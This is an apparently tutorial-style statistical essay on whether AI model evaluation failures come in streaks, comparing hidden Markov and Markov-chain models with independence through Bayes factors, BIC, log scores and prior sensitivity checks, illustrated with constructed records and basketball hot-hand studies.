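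States with nearly equal failure rates are hard to tell apart. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, identify three situations in which the outcomes of a two-state model look almost independent: the states have similar failure rates, the state hardly persists, or the system rarely enters one of the states. As the outcomes get closer to independent, the amount of data needed to learn the model's parameters grows very quickly. In the worst case, halving the gap between the failure rates multiplies the number of outcomes needed by about 64, and halving λ multiplies it by about 16.

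Two models can be hard to tell apart even when the states within each have very different failure rates. A second model could have a good state with a failure rate of 7.3 percent, lasting 100 items on average, and a bad state with a failure rate of 34 percent, lasting 11. It would have the same overall failure rate as the model with rates of 2 and 18 percent, and the same correlation between outcomes at every distance. Pairs of outcomes therefore can't distinguish the two models. Only patterns of three or more outcomes can, and those are noisier. The failure rate in the good state is still more than three times as high in the second model as in the first.

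Extra states can also capture features of the data unrelated to bad spells. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated data from two-state models and added features such as outliers and differences between individuals. Standard criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, tended to select more than two states because the extra states captured features the basic model left out. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule can reliably choose a sensible number of states.

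A switching model that ignores item difficulty can mistake a block of hard items for a streak. If an evaluator runs 100 easy items and then 100 hard ones, the switching model will probably find a "bad state" that begins around item 101. Letting the failure rate depend on both the state and the item fixes this. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues partly do so by giving each dataset its own success rate in each state, but this can't account for hard questions that are next to each other within a dataset.

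Even a model that includes difficulty may find distinct states that barely persist. Calvo, Armero and Spezia (2023), in *A Bayesian hidden Markov model for assessing the hot hand phenomenon*, fitted a "hot" and a "cold" state to 11,042 shots by the Miami Heat, using shot distance as a measure of difficulty. They found that the two states were clearly different and that cold streaks were more common than hot ones. But the chance of switching was 38 percent from cold to hot and 59 percent from hot to cold, so λ is only 0.03, and the state at one shot barely helps predict the state at the next.

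Calvo and colleagues estimate a probability of around 25 percent for a cold streak of more than three shots. If the team's state were independent from shot to shot, with a 61 percent chance of being cold each time, that probability would still be about 23 percent. In the fitted model, a shot from 20 feet almost always misses when the team is cold and almost always goes in when it is hot, so for long shots the hidden state is nearly equivalent to the outcome.

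An evaluator should therefore check that the states differ in failure rate and that they persist. Passing both checks doesn't establish what a state is. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, who make both checks, fitted three states to Claude's outcomes and describe them as statistical constructs, not internal states of the language model. A two-state model will also fit a gradual decline in accuracy reasonably well, by assigning early items to the good state and late items to the bad state, even though there was no abrupt switch.

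Better evidence about what a state represents has to come from outside the pass/fail record. An evaluator can check whether the estimated high-failure periods coincide with logged provider errors, or whether they disappear in fresh copies of the same items.

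## How is a streak model weighed against independence?

The Markov chain, with its best-fitting failure rates of 30 and 7.8 percent, makes the constructed record of 201 outcomes 37 times as probable as the independence model does with its best-fitting rate of 10 percent. This comparison favors the chain, because the chain has one more rate to adjust and is identical to the independence model when both its rates are 10 percent, so its best fit can never be worse. Bayesian comparison corrects for this by averaging the probability each model gives the record over all the rates the model might have had, instead of using only the best-fitting ones.

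### Averaging over the unknown rates

A prior is the probability distribution we give to a model's unknown rates before we see the data. The uniform prior, for example, treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over its prior:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | rates, model) × prior(rates) d(rates)

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. It converts the odds between the models before the data into the odds after them:

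posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Averaging penalizes the more flexible model. A chain with uniform priors gives weight to failure rates such as 90 percent after a failure or 60 percent after a pass, which make the constructed record almost impossible. For the record's 200 transitions, averaging reduces the probability under independence to 5.3 percent of its best value and the probability under the chain to 1.2 percent of its best value. The chain's reduction is larger because it has two rates that could be badly wrong. This removes most of the chain's 37-fold advantage.

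### The closed form for a Markov chain

Both models can treat the first outcome in the same way, so it cancels out. That leaves 200 outcomes, 20 of them failures. If they are independent with failure rate *p*, their probability is *p*²⁰ × (1 − *p*)¹⁸⁰. The average of this over a uniform prior is a standard integral, the beta function:

∫ *p*^*f* × (1 − *p*)^*s* d*p* = B(*f* + 1, *s* + 1) = *f*! × *s*! / (*f* + *s* + 1)!

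Each transition involves only one of the chain's two rates, so the integral splits into two of the same kind. Write FF for the number of steps from failure to failure, FP for failure to pass, and so on. The Bayes factor for the chain against independence is then two beta functions divided by one:

```
B(FF + 1, FP + 1) × B(PF + 1, PP + 1) / B(FF + PF + 1, FP + PP + 1)

= B(7, 15) × B(15, 167) / B(21, 181)
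= (1.23 × 10⁻⁶) × (2.16 × 10⁻²³) / (3.08 × 10⁻³⁰)
= 8.6
```

For other beta priors, with parameters *a* and *b*, we replace each "+ 1" with "+ *a*" for failures or "+ *b*" for passes, and divide each beta function by B(*a*, *b*). *Predictive Bayesian selection of multistep Markov chains* (Chang, 2017) generalizes this to chains with any number of possible outcomes and any length of memory.

If we thought the two models equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 8.6 to 1 in favor of the chain, so its probability is 8.6/9.6, or about 0.90. For someone who gave streaks only a one in ten chance, the posterior odds are 8.6 to 9, a probability of about 0.49. Both calculations use uniform priors for the rates, and other priors would give a different Bayes factor.

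### The *p*-value answers another question

The exact *p*-value for this record was 0.0053, but from even prior odds, the probability of independence is 10 percent. To see how the two measures diverge, we can change the number of adjacent failures and leave everything else in the record alone:

| Failures that directly follow a failure | ρ | Exact *p*-value | Bayes factor for the chain | Probability of the chain, from even odds |
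|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.027 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.0053 | 8.6 | 90% |

A record with five adjacent pairs is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it is less than twice as probable under the chain as under independence. The *p*-value uses only the independence model, under which five pairs are rare. A chain with unknown rates doesn't make them very likely either.

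In the first row, the Bayes factor of 0.18 means that the record is nearly six times as probable under independence as under the chain. This is evidence in favour of independence, which a *p*-value can't provide. The *p*-value of 0.59 shows only that the order is unremarkable.

Ly, whose dissertation recommends Bayes factors to replace or supplement *p*-values, describes them as refining the usual choice between rejecting and not rejecting a hypothesis. An evaluator deciding whether to publish an error bar may still need a threshold, but she can report the Bayes factor too.

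Sun (2004), in *Detecting the Hot Hand*, applied the same reasoning to the basketball debate. He argued that failing to reject a constant shooting percentage did not make it more probable than a hot hand, because nobody had calculated how well a hot-hand model would fit the data. For each of 16 professional players, he simulated 10,000 sequences with a constant success rate and 10,000 from a two-state model in which the states' success rates differed by 60 percentage points. An ordinary runs test flagged only 18.7 percent of the streaky sequences.

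Sun then measured how much the correlation between neighbouring shots varied within each sequence. On average, 46 percent of the constant-rate simulations varied at least as much as the real record, compared with 73 percent of the streaky ones. He treated these percentages as the probability of the data under each model and gave the hot hand an average probability of 68 percent.

But these percentages are tail probabilities, like *p*-values, and they are biased towards the streaky model. For one player, 98.86 percent of the constant-rate simulations and 99.99 percent of the streaky ones varied at least as much as his real record. Under Sun's method, this is very slight evidence for a hot hand. But about 1.1 percent of constant-rate simulations were steadier than he was, compared with only 0.01 percent of streaky ones, so his record is evidence for a constant rate. A Bayes factor avoids this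 mistake because it uses the probability of the record that occurred.

### A Bayes factor for a switching model

The closed form works because we can see from each transition which rate applied. In a switching model the state is hidden, so we need the whole sequence, not just the four transition counts.

In *A Bayesian test for the hot hand phenomenon*, Wetzels, Tutschkow and colleagues (2016) developed a Bayes factor that compares a constant success rate with a hidden Markov model that has a hot state and a cold state. The probability of switching is the same in both directions, so the hidden Markov model has three unknown parameters: the two success rates and the switching probability. Each has a uniform prior, with suitable restrictions.

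An order restriction requires the hot state to have the higher success rate. This identifies the states but doesn't change the Bayes factor if both are equally likely at the start and share one switching probability. Swapping their names then gives the same predictions, so the average over half the possible pairs of rates equals the average over all of them. Restricting the switching probability to less than one half would change the Bayes factor, because it would exclude systems that tend to change state after every item, which produce fewer streaks than independence would.

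The constructed model with failure rates of 2 and 18 percent fits this rule, with a switching probability of 0.05. With a single switching probability, each state takes up half of a long test on average, so the model poorly describes a service that fails badly for only a few minutes a day. An evaluator who suspects short, rare outages should allow two switching probabilities, which adds a fourth parameter to average over.

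We calculate the marginal likelihood by running the forward algorithm for many combinations of parameters and averaging the results. For the sequence fail, pass, fail, the constructed model gave a likelihood of 0.0125. If we keep the failure rates but raise the switching probability to 0.2, the likelihood falls to 0.0103. At 0.5, the state no longer persists and the likelihood is 0.0090, the same as under independence. If our prior gives these three switching probabilities equal weight, the marginal likelihood is the average of the three likelihoods, 0.0106. The Bayes factor against independence with a 10 percent failure rate is then 1.2, which is almost no evidence, as expected from only three outcomes.

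A real test also averages over the failure rates. With 50 values for each of the three parameters, that takes 125,000 runs of the forward algorithm, which a laptop can easily handle. A model with ten parameters would need far too many runs. *Bayes factor model comparison for psychological science* (2021), a dissertation, uses bridge sampling for such cases. Bridge sampling draws parameter values from the fitted model and from a simpler distribution whose total probability is known, then uses the overlap between them to estimate the marginal likelihood.

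A Markov chain with a longer memory also avoids the hidden states, and it has a closed form. Chang points out that such chains can approximate a hidden Markov model as closely as one likes, but the number of rates doubles with each extra item of memory. In the constructed switching model, outcomes ten items apart are still somewhat correlated, and a chain with a memory of ten items would need 1,024 rates, more than five times the number of outcomes in the record.

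Wetzels and colleagues ran simulations and analyzed data from basketball and psychology. They concluded that compelling evidence for or against streaks is hard to obtain unless the sequence is very long or the streakiness is extreme.

A rough calculation for the constructed switching model agrees with this. If an evaluator knew all its parameters, each item would on average add about 0.007 to the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and she would need around 650 items to expect a ratio of 100. If the two states failed 20 and 80 percent of the time instead, each item would add about 0.1, and 50 items would be enough. In practice she doesn't know the parameters and has to average over them, so she needs more items. A benchmark of 200 items will therefore usually leave the question open unless the failure rate in bad spells is very high.

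### Where BIC can mislead

Many people skip the averaging and use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which needs only a model's best fit:

BIC = *k* × ln(*n*) − 2 × ln(highest likelihood)

Here *k* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of outcomes, and a lower BIC is better. As Chang notes, BIC uses neither a prior nor a posterior despite its name, although under some conditions it approximates a Bayes factor. The approximation is the exponential of half the difference between two models' BICs.

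For the constructed record, BIC is 135.3 for independence and 133.4 for the chain, so the approximate Bayes factor is *e*^0.95, or 2.6. The exact value with uniform priors is 8.6.

Most of the gap comes from *n*. BIC penalises the chain's second rate as if all 200 transitions informed it, but only 20 transitions follow a failure. If we penalise each rate according to the number of transitions that inform it (20 and 180), the approximation rises to 8.7. This adjustment doesn't always bring the approximation that close, but when failures are rare, BIC penalises the rate after a failure too heavily because very few outcomes inform it.

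Chang's simulations support this. He generated sequences from chains with a known length of memory and checked which length each criterion selected. BIC was the most conservative, and when the true memory was long, it needed the most data to select the correct length.

BIC penalizes a model for its number of parameters. If both states of a switching model have the same failure rate, the switching probability has no effect, so the number of parameters no longer measures how flexible the model is. BIC can also select too many states when every candidate model leaves out a real feature of the data, as Pohle and colleagues found with the standard criteria.

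More surprisingly, Chang found that using Bayes factors with uniform priors led him to select too long a memory, and more consistently so as the data grew. He thinks this may be harmless, since a longer chain can make the same predictions as a shorter one. But in theory, more data should make this error less likely, and the comparison here behaves that way. When the failure rate is 10 percent after both failures and passes, the Bayes factor for the chain is 0.18, and it falls to 0.06 if the record is ten times as long with the same proportions. Chang's result is therefore not a good reason to distrust the simple two-rate comparison.

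### Forecasting outcomes held back from the fitting

The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a statistical model gave to each outcome, based on the outcomes before it. With a uniform prior, after *f* failures in *n* outcomes, the forecast probability that the next item fails is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This starts at 50 percent, which is far too high for an AI model that fails a tenth of the time. The data have to correct that starting forecast once under independence but twice under the chain, because the chain uses separate counts for items after a failure and items after a pass.

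The predictive log score leaves out this learning period, so the prior matters much less. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues use such a score to compare their models of Claude and GPT.

For the constructed record, we hold back one transition at a time and fit both models to the other 199. When we hold back a transition from failure to failure, 5 of the other 19 transitions from a failure lead to another failure. The chain's forecast probability of a failure is then (5 + 1)/(19 + 2), or 28.6 percent.

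| Step held back | Number | Probability, chain | Probability, independence | Total gain for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to failure | 6 | 28.6% | 10.0% | +6.33 |
| Failure to pass | 14 | 66.7% | 89.6% | −4.13 |
| Pass to failure | 14 | 7.7% | 10.0% | −3.53 |
| Pass to pass | 166 | 91.7% | 89.6% | +3.96 |

The chain's log score is 2.6 higher, but the standard error of the difference, estimated from how much the gain varies between steps, is about 3.0. So the chain forecasts this record better, but we can't be confident that it would do so for another 200 outcomes. Its gain on the six adjacent failures is more than 2.6, and it scores lower overall on the rest of the record.

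Choosing a model by log score alone would be a mistake, because the chain would score higher in more than a fifth of random orders of the record's 20 failures, though often by very little. One reason is that the chain can also gain by predicting fewer adjacent failures than expected by chance. The Bayes factor would favour the chain in only about 3 percent of random orders, because its penalty for the chain's extra rate is larger here and grows with the length of the record.

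The method in Chang's study of free throws in professional basketball can choose the wrong model. Chang compared models by their scores on held-back data and found some dependence in 23 percent of player-seasons over three seasons. He also tested the method on simulated shots based on LeBron James's 2016–17 season (471 successes in 693 attempts). When the simulated shots were independent, the method correctly chose independence about 83 percent of the time, a false-alarm rate of about 17 percent. When each shot depended on the one before, it detected the dependence slightly less than half the time. If other players' records behave similarly, false alarms could account for much of the 23 percent.

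Some of the dependence he found was also not streakiness. In two of the three seasons, James shot better after a miss than otherwise, which gives a negative ρ. The dependent model can therefore win without a streak, so the fitted rates need to be checked before calling the result one.

The comparison also depends on which outcomes the evaluator holds back. If she removes single outcomes from the middle of a bad spell, a switching model can use the failures on both sides to infer which state the system was in, which it can't do when forecasting a new session. Chang held back whole games, and the equivalent for a language model is whole sessions.

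### A third candidate with unequal difficulty

A probability of 0.90 for the chain assumes that the chain and independence with one constant rate are the only possibilities. But anything that groups failures together, including a block of hard questions, will explain them better than a constant rate does.

Suppose again that other models' results mark 40 items of the constructed record as hard, and that these form one block with 15 of the 20 failures. We can add a difficulty model, in which outcomes are independent but hard and easy items have different failure rates. Leaving out the first item, an easy one that the model passed, there are 15 failures in 40 hard items and 5 in 160 easy ones. With uniform priors on both rates, the Bayes factor against a single constant rate is

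B(16, 26) × B(6, 156) / B(21, 181) ≈ 1,500,000

The chain scored 8.6. If we thought the three models equally likely beforehand, the chain's probability is now less than one in 100,000. It was 90 percent earlier because we had no better explanation to compare it with.

This doesn't rule out serial dependence, because failures might still be more likely after other failures within the hard block. To test that, we need a model that includes both influences, with separate failure rates after a failure and after a pass for each level of difficulty. Suppose that all six adjacent pairs are in the hard block, and that the items just before the block and at its end are passes. The failure rate on hard items is then 40 percent after a failure (6 of 15) and 36 percent after a pass (9 of 25). On easy items, none of the five failures is followed by another. The Bayes factor favours difficulty alone by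 about 13 to 1. Part of this is a penalty for adding two unknown rates, but the added rates also barely improve the fit, because 40 percent is so close to 36.

As with shuffling within groups, the difficulty labels have to come from outside the record. If the evaluator uses the record to locate the hard block, the difficulty model will fit any stretch with an unusual failure rate, so it would fit a 40-item service fault as well as a block of hard items.

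Giving each item its own unknown failure rate doesn't help either when the AI model has tried each item only once. If the items' rates are independent draws from the same distribution, the resulting statistical model gives exactly the same probabilities as one with a single constant rate. Telling the two apart requires labels, groups or repeated attempts at the same items.

A switching model can include difficulty in the same equation as the hidden state. Calvo and colleagues did this with the distance of each basketball shot, and their general model also allows each match its own success rates and switching probabilities. An evaluator could use other models' failure rates in place of distance and treat each session as a match. She would then compare this model with one that keeps the difficulty and session terms but has no hidden state. If the hidden state still improves the Bayes factor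 or the log score, something other than the difficulty she measured must explain the improvement, though it could be a feature of the items that her labels missed.

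## How far does the verdict depend on the prior?

The Bayes factor of 8.6 for the 201-item record was calculated with uniform priors. An evaluator who expects low failure rates might prefer Beta(1,9), a beta distribution with a mean of 10 percent that gives steadily less weight to higher rates. If she uses it for every rate in both models, the factor falls only to 7.0. With Beta(1,99), whose mean is 1 percent, it falls to 0.013, which favours independence by 77 to 1.

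To see why, we can split the Bayes factor into two predictions. In each of these comparisons, the chain's failure rate after a pass has the same prior as the single rate under independence, so both models account equally well for the 180 items that follow a pass. They differ only on the 20 items that follow a failure:

Bayes factor = P(outcomes after a failure | prior for that rate) / P(the same outcomes | rate estimated from the items after a pass)

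Six of those 20 items failed.

| Prior on every rate | Probability of six failures in 20, chain | Probability of six failures in 20, independence | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.8% | 0.55% | 8.6 |
| Beta(1,9) | 3.2% | 0.46% | 7.0 |
| Beta(1,99) | 0.001% | 0.075% | 0.013 |

A Beta(1,9) prior keeps a failure rate of 30 percent plausible. Beta(1,99) gives rates above 10 percent a probability of about one in 34,000, so six failures in 20 look nearly impossible under the chain model. This prior lowers the independence model's score less, because the 180 items after a pass already raise that model's estimated failure rate to about 5 percent. Beta(1,99) doesn't suit a test with an expected failure rate near 10 percent, but it is a natural choice for a safety test, where failures are rare.

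### Four failures in a thousand items

The second constructed example is typical of a safety test. The record has 1,001 outcomes, begins and ends with a pass, and contains four failures, two of them adjacent. One of the four items after a failure therefore failed, compared with three of the 996 items after a pass. With uniform priors, the probability of exactly one failure among the four items is

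```
chain:         4 × B(2, 4)                   = 20%
independence:  4 × B(5, 997) / B(4, 994)     = 1.6%
Bayes factor:  20 / 1.58                     = 12.7
```

The 4 is the number of ways to choose which item failed, and it cancels out. The next table also gives the result for a record in which no two of the four failures are adjacent.

| Prior for the rate after a failure | Prior for the other rates | Bayes factor for the chain, two failures adjacent | Bayes factor for the chain, none adjacent |
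|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 12.7 | 0.20 |
| Beta(1,99) | Beta(1,99) | 2.6 | 0.98 |
| Uniform | Beta(1,99) | 13.9 | 0.20 |

If the prior for the failure rate after a failure is uniform, every count of failures from zero to four among the four items that follow a failure has a probability of 20 percent. The chain therefore gives a 20 percent chance of no adjacent pair of failures, while independence gives 98 percent. A record with no adjacent pair then favours independence by about 5 to 1, but only over a chain whose failure rate after a failure could as easily be 90 percent as 10 percent. With a Beta(1,99) prior, the chain gives a 96 percent chance of no adjacent pair, so the same record is almost no evidence for either model.

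When two failures are adjacent, exactly one of the four items that follow a failure is itself a failure. A Beta(1,99) prior gives this outcome a probability of 3.8 percent, against 1.4 percent under independence, a ratio of 2.6. Changing only the prior for the failure rate after a failure to uniform raises the 3.8 percent to 20 percent and the ratio to 13.9. The prior for the other rates hardly matters, because the data for them come from 996 items.

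With so few informative items, the estimates also depend on the prior. The estimated failure rate after a failure is 33 percent with the uniform prior and 1.9 percent with Beta(1,99). Ten times as many outcomes in the same proportions (40 failures, ten of them directly after another) would settle the matter, because the factor would exceed a billion with either prior, even though it would be about 18,000 times larger with uniform priors than with Beta(1,99). The absence of adjacent failures is much less informative. If none of the 40 failures were adjacent, uniform priors would favour independence by 35 to 1, but Beta(1,99) would give a factor of 0.84, which is close to 1 and so is almost no evidence either way.

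### Why more data does not remove the problem

With plenty of data, the prior hardly affects an estimate, but it still affects a Bayes factor. This is the Jeffreys-Lindley effect, which Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, describes with a short formula. Applied to persistence, it says

Bayes factor for independence ≈ (τ / σ) × exp(−*z*² / 2)

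σ is the standard error of the measured ρ, *z* is the number of standard errors between that ρ and zero, and τ is the width of the prior for ρ under the streak model. The formula assumes that the prior is much wider than the standard error.

Suppose that ρ is always three standard errors above zero, which gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.003. Two evaluators use bell-curve priors centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with 0.05. The full calculation, without the approximation, gives:

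| Outcomes | Measured ρ | Bayes factor for streaks, wide prior | Bayes factor for streaks, narrow prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.21 | 12 | 3.7 |
| 20,000 | 0.021 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0021 | 0.13 | 1.3 |

At 20,000 outcomes, both evaluators estimate ρ at 0.021, yet their Bayes factors differ ninefold. Each prior is almost flat near the measured value, so it has little effect on the estimate. But the Bayes factor also depends on how much of the prior lies near that value. Most of the wide prior covers values of ρ that the data have ruled out, and that share grows with the length of the test. At two million outcomes, the Bayes factor under the wide prior favours independence by about 8 to 1, although the *p*-value is the same as in the first row.

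Harold Jeffreys noted in 1939 that Bayes factors and *p*-values change differently as the sample grows, and Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 how far they could diverge. Maurice Bartlett soon pointed out that Lindley had left the width of the prior out of his formula. Cousins reports that statisticians still disagree about how to resolve the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and how much it matters.

The effect is strongest for an infinitely wide prior, which favours independence whatever the data. For this reason, *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) warns about using improper priors (priors whose total probability is infinite) in tests. A uniform prior on a failure rate avoids this problem because the rate must lie between 0 and 1. However, a flat prior on the effect of the last failure in an autoregressive logistic model is improper, because that effect is measured in log-odds, which have no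 limits.

The reversal in the last row also requires the outcomes to be almost exactly independent. Cousins explains that the paradox arises when the null hypothesis is much more precise than the measurement, which is often realistic in particle physics. In an AI evaluation with two million outcomes, ρ would have to be much closer to zero than 0.0007, which is hard to believe when servers are shared and questions are related. For a test of that size, it makes more sense to report the estimate of ρ with its error bar.

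### Differences in rates or in odds

If you only try wider and narrower versions of one type of prior, you can completely miss how much the verdict depends on the prior. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compares two Bayes factors for testing whether two groups have the same rate. The same mathematics applies to the failure rates after a failure and after a pass. One method gives the two rates independent beta priors, as in the examples above. The other puts a prior on their average log-odds and on the difference between their log-odds.

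Suppose two groups of 100 people each have no cases of an illness. With independent uniform priors, the data favour equal rates by 50.75 to 1, but with the log-odds method they do so by only 1.40 to 1. The uniform prior for the second group's rate has a mean of 50 percent even if the first group's rate is close to zero, so the alternative hypothesis predicts a large difference and fits the data badly. The log-odds method predicts small differences when the rates are small.

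In an aspirin trial, 26 of 11,034 people on a placebo had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. The method with independent beta priors favoured no difference by 19.78 to 1, while the log-odds method favoured a difference by 5.36 to 1. Dablander and colleagues also reanalysed 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The two methods always favoured the same hypothesis in those studies, but when rates were very low or very high, changing the settings of the beta priors did not remove the difference in how strongly they favoured it. The estimated differences between the groups were very similar under both methods.

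For the 1,001-item record, the log-odds approach assumes that a failure multiplies the odds of failing the next item by an unknown number. We give the logarithm of this number a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the multiplier has a 95 percent probability of lying between about one seventh and seven. If we set the failure rate to 0.4 percent both after a pass and under independence, the Bayes factor for the chain is about 1.6 with two adjacent failures and 0.99 with none. That is even less evidence than with Beta(1,99).

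Dablander and colleagues recommend the log-odds method as the default for comparing two proportions. This is convincing for medicine, because a treatment rarely raises a risk from 0.4 percent to 50 percent. But a service outage could easily raise an AI model's failure rate that much. An evaluator who mainly suspects outages has good reason to keep a wide prior for the rate after a failure. The log-odds method better suits one who suspects that wrong answers in the context slightly raise the risk of another failure.

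### Priors for switching models

A switching model needs a prior for how long its states last. A uniform prior on the probability of staying in a state puts half its weight on states that last less than two items on average. Only 5 percent is on states that average at least 20 items, as the states do in the constructed model with failure rates of 2 and 18 percent. Most of the weight is therefore on states too brief to produce a bad spell. A Beta(19,1) prior puts 62 percent of its weight on states that average at least 20 items.

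A prior can also favor too much persistence. With a Beta(999,1) prior on a single staying probability, there is an 83 percent chance that the state never changes during a 201-item test. Failures are independent within a record if the state never changes, so under this prior the switching model makes nearly the same predictions as independence. A prior that required each state to be more likely to stay than to change would also have ruled out the short-lived hot state that Calvo and colleagues found in basketball.

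The prior for the gap between the states has a similar effect to the prior for the chain's rate after a failure. If the failure rate in each state has a uniform prior, the expected rates are 33 percent in the better state and 67 percent in the worse. The prior probability that both rates are below 20 percent is then only 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for the single rate under independence. If the data show that both rates are that low, this difference alone lowers the Bayes factor for the switching model by a factor of about five. A very narrow prior for the gap avoids this penalty, but it makes the two states almost the same, so the Bayes factor stays near 1 whatever the data are.

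The number of states also needs a prior, and equal weights favor streaks. If an evaluator considers one to five states equally likely, she gives independence (one state) a prior probability of 20 percent and streaks 80 percent. She could instead give independence half the weight and divide the rest among the other models. Reporting a separate Bayes factor for each number of states is even clearer.

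### How to choose a prior and check it

Dablander and colleagues advise researchers to look at what their models predict. In a prior predictive check, researchers do this by drawing rates from the prior, simulating whole records with those rates, and judging whether the records look like plausible evaluations. Under independence with a uniform prior, every number of failures from 0 to 1,001 is equally likely, so a record with four or fewer has a probability of only 0.5 percent. With Beta(1,99), that probability is 38 percent, which is much more realistic for a safety test. In a 201-item test, however, Beta(1,99) gives 20 or more failures a probability of about one in 4,000, so the evaluator should have known not to use it for the first record.

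The evaluator should also count how many failures directly follow another failure in the simulated records, since this statistic decides the comparison, and ask whether she would have expected that many. Both models can share a sensible prior for the overall failure rate and still give very different predictions about what follows a failure.

Earlier evaluations can supply a prior. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses beta priors for the pass rates of individual prompts. Its method needs no data from other models, but the paper cites recent work that uses older models' results to evaluate a new one. Suppose that in tests of a previous version, five of the 50 items that followed a failure also failed. Adding these counts to a uniform prior gives Beta(6,46), which has a mean of 11.5 percent. If we use this prior for items that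 follow a failure and Beta(1,99) for the rest, the Bayes factor for the 1,001-item record is 21 with two adjacent failures and 0.63 with none.

So an informative prior can produce stronger evidence for streaks than a uniform one, because it puts more weight near the rate of one in four in the record. But it is useful only to the extent that the earlier tests resemble the new one. If an outage caused the earlier streaks and the provider has since fixed the fault, the old counts are weak evidence about the new version. An evaluator who is unsure how similar the tests are can count each old outcome as, for example, a fifth of an outcome, which gives Beta(2,10) and changes the factors to 22 and 0.53.

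No single prior is obviously right, so the evaluator should try several. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to vary the settings of the prior over a range and report the Bayes factor as a function of them. It notes that reporting guidelines for Bayesian analysis regularly ask for this. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) does it with ten prior widths for an experiment on language and plots the results. For the 1,001-item record, we can keep Beta(1,99) on the other rates and change only the prior after a failure:

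| Prior after a failure | Mean | Bayes factor, two failures adjacent | Bayes factor, none adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), uniform | 50% | 13.9 | 0.20 |
| Beta(1,3) | 25% | 19.8 | 0.44 |
| Beta(1,9) | 10% | 16.0 | 0.71 |
| Beta(1,19) | 5% | 10.4 | 0.84 |
| Beta(1,99) | 1% | 2.6 | 0.98 |
| Beta(1,999) | 0.1% | 0.28 | 1.01 |

Two adjacent failures favour streaks by between 2.6 to 1 and 20 to 1 when the prior mean for the failure rate after a failure is from 1 to 50 percent. In the last row they count against streaks, but that row's prior mean is below the 0.4 percent failure rate in the whole record, so it hardly describes streaks.

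*bayprior* (2026), software for choosing priors in clinical trials, includes a similar check. In its worked example, the estimated response rate changes with the prior but stays above the 30 percent threshold for every prior in the grid, so the conclusion holds. For streaks, the conclusion would hold if a decision, such as whether to widen the error bar, were the same in every row with a reasonable prior.

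The Bayes factor also has an upper limit, whatever the prior. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) recounts the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery's result that a hypothesis gets its largest Bayes factor from a prior that puts all its weight on the value that makes the data most probable. In the record with two adjacent failures, that value is a 25 percent failure rate after a failure, and no prior for this rate can give a Bayes factor above 29. If no failures are adjacent, the limit is 1.02.

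An evaluator who sees this table before choosing a prior can pick almost any verdict. She should write down the main prior and the range of alternatives before running the test, just as she must choose the statistic before running a shuffle test.

### Does the sensitivity discredit the Bayes factor?

Critics have a strong case. According to *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing*, the recommended default settings of four Bayes factors usually bias the result for or against the null hypothesis. On the 1,001-item record, for example, two analysts using different but respectable default priors could report Bayes factors of 12.7 to 1 and 2.6 to 1 for streaks. If no two failures were adjacent, one would report evidence of independence and the other would report nothing. A shuffle test needs no prior for the rates, so both analysts would find that at least two of the four failures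 are adjacent in 1.2 percent of random orders.

*Prior sensitivity in theory testing* takes the opposite view, calling sensitivity "an attractive feature" when a model's parameters correspond to things that a theory covers. The prior is then part of the theory, so different theories should get different results. "Outages make most items fail" and "a wrong answer slightly raises the risk of another" are different claims about an AI model, although both fit the same Markov chain. The *p*-value of 0.012 doesn't show which of them the record supports.

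The defence is more persuasive for the 1,001-item record than for the example with two million outcomes. Only four outcomes in the 1,001-item record bear on what happens after a failure, so a firm answer that didn't depend on the prior would require information the record doesn't contain. In the larger example, the data determine ρ very precisely, yet the Bayes factor still depends on how much prior weight the analyst gave to large values of ρ that nobody now believes.

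Asking only whether failures are more likely after a failure doesn't necessarily remove the dependence on the prior. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* reports that Bayes factors for informative hypotheses, such as one rate being higher than another, don't depend on the scale of the prior. But in the record with no adjacent failures, with uniform priors on both rates, four passes after four failures lower the estimated failure rate after a failure only from 50 percent to 17 percent, still far above the 0.5 percent rate after a pass. The probability that failures are more likely after a failure is then 97.5 percent, or about 40 to 1. With Beta(1,99) priors on both rates, it is 64 percent.

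### Reporting a range over priors

Imprecise probability is a way to report this disagreement without resolving it. It replaces the single prior with a set of plausible ones, updates each on the data, and gives the lowest and highest results. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses, and the set contains every Beta(α, β) with α and β between 1 and 3. The estimated probability of heads is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β), which ranges from 29 to 43 percent.

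This example comes from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives a range of 31 to 38 percent, which doesn't follow from its priors. Its method, HIP-LLM, divides an AI model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into groups of related tasks. It assumes that the groups' success rates within a domain come from a shared beta distribution, so results on one group inform the estimates for the others. It then weights the groups by how often users are expected to bring such tasks.

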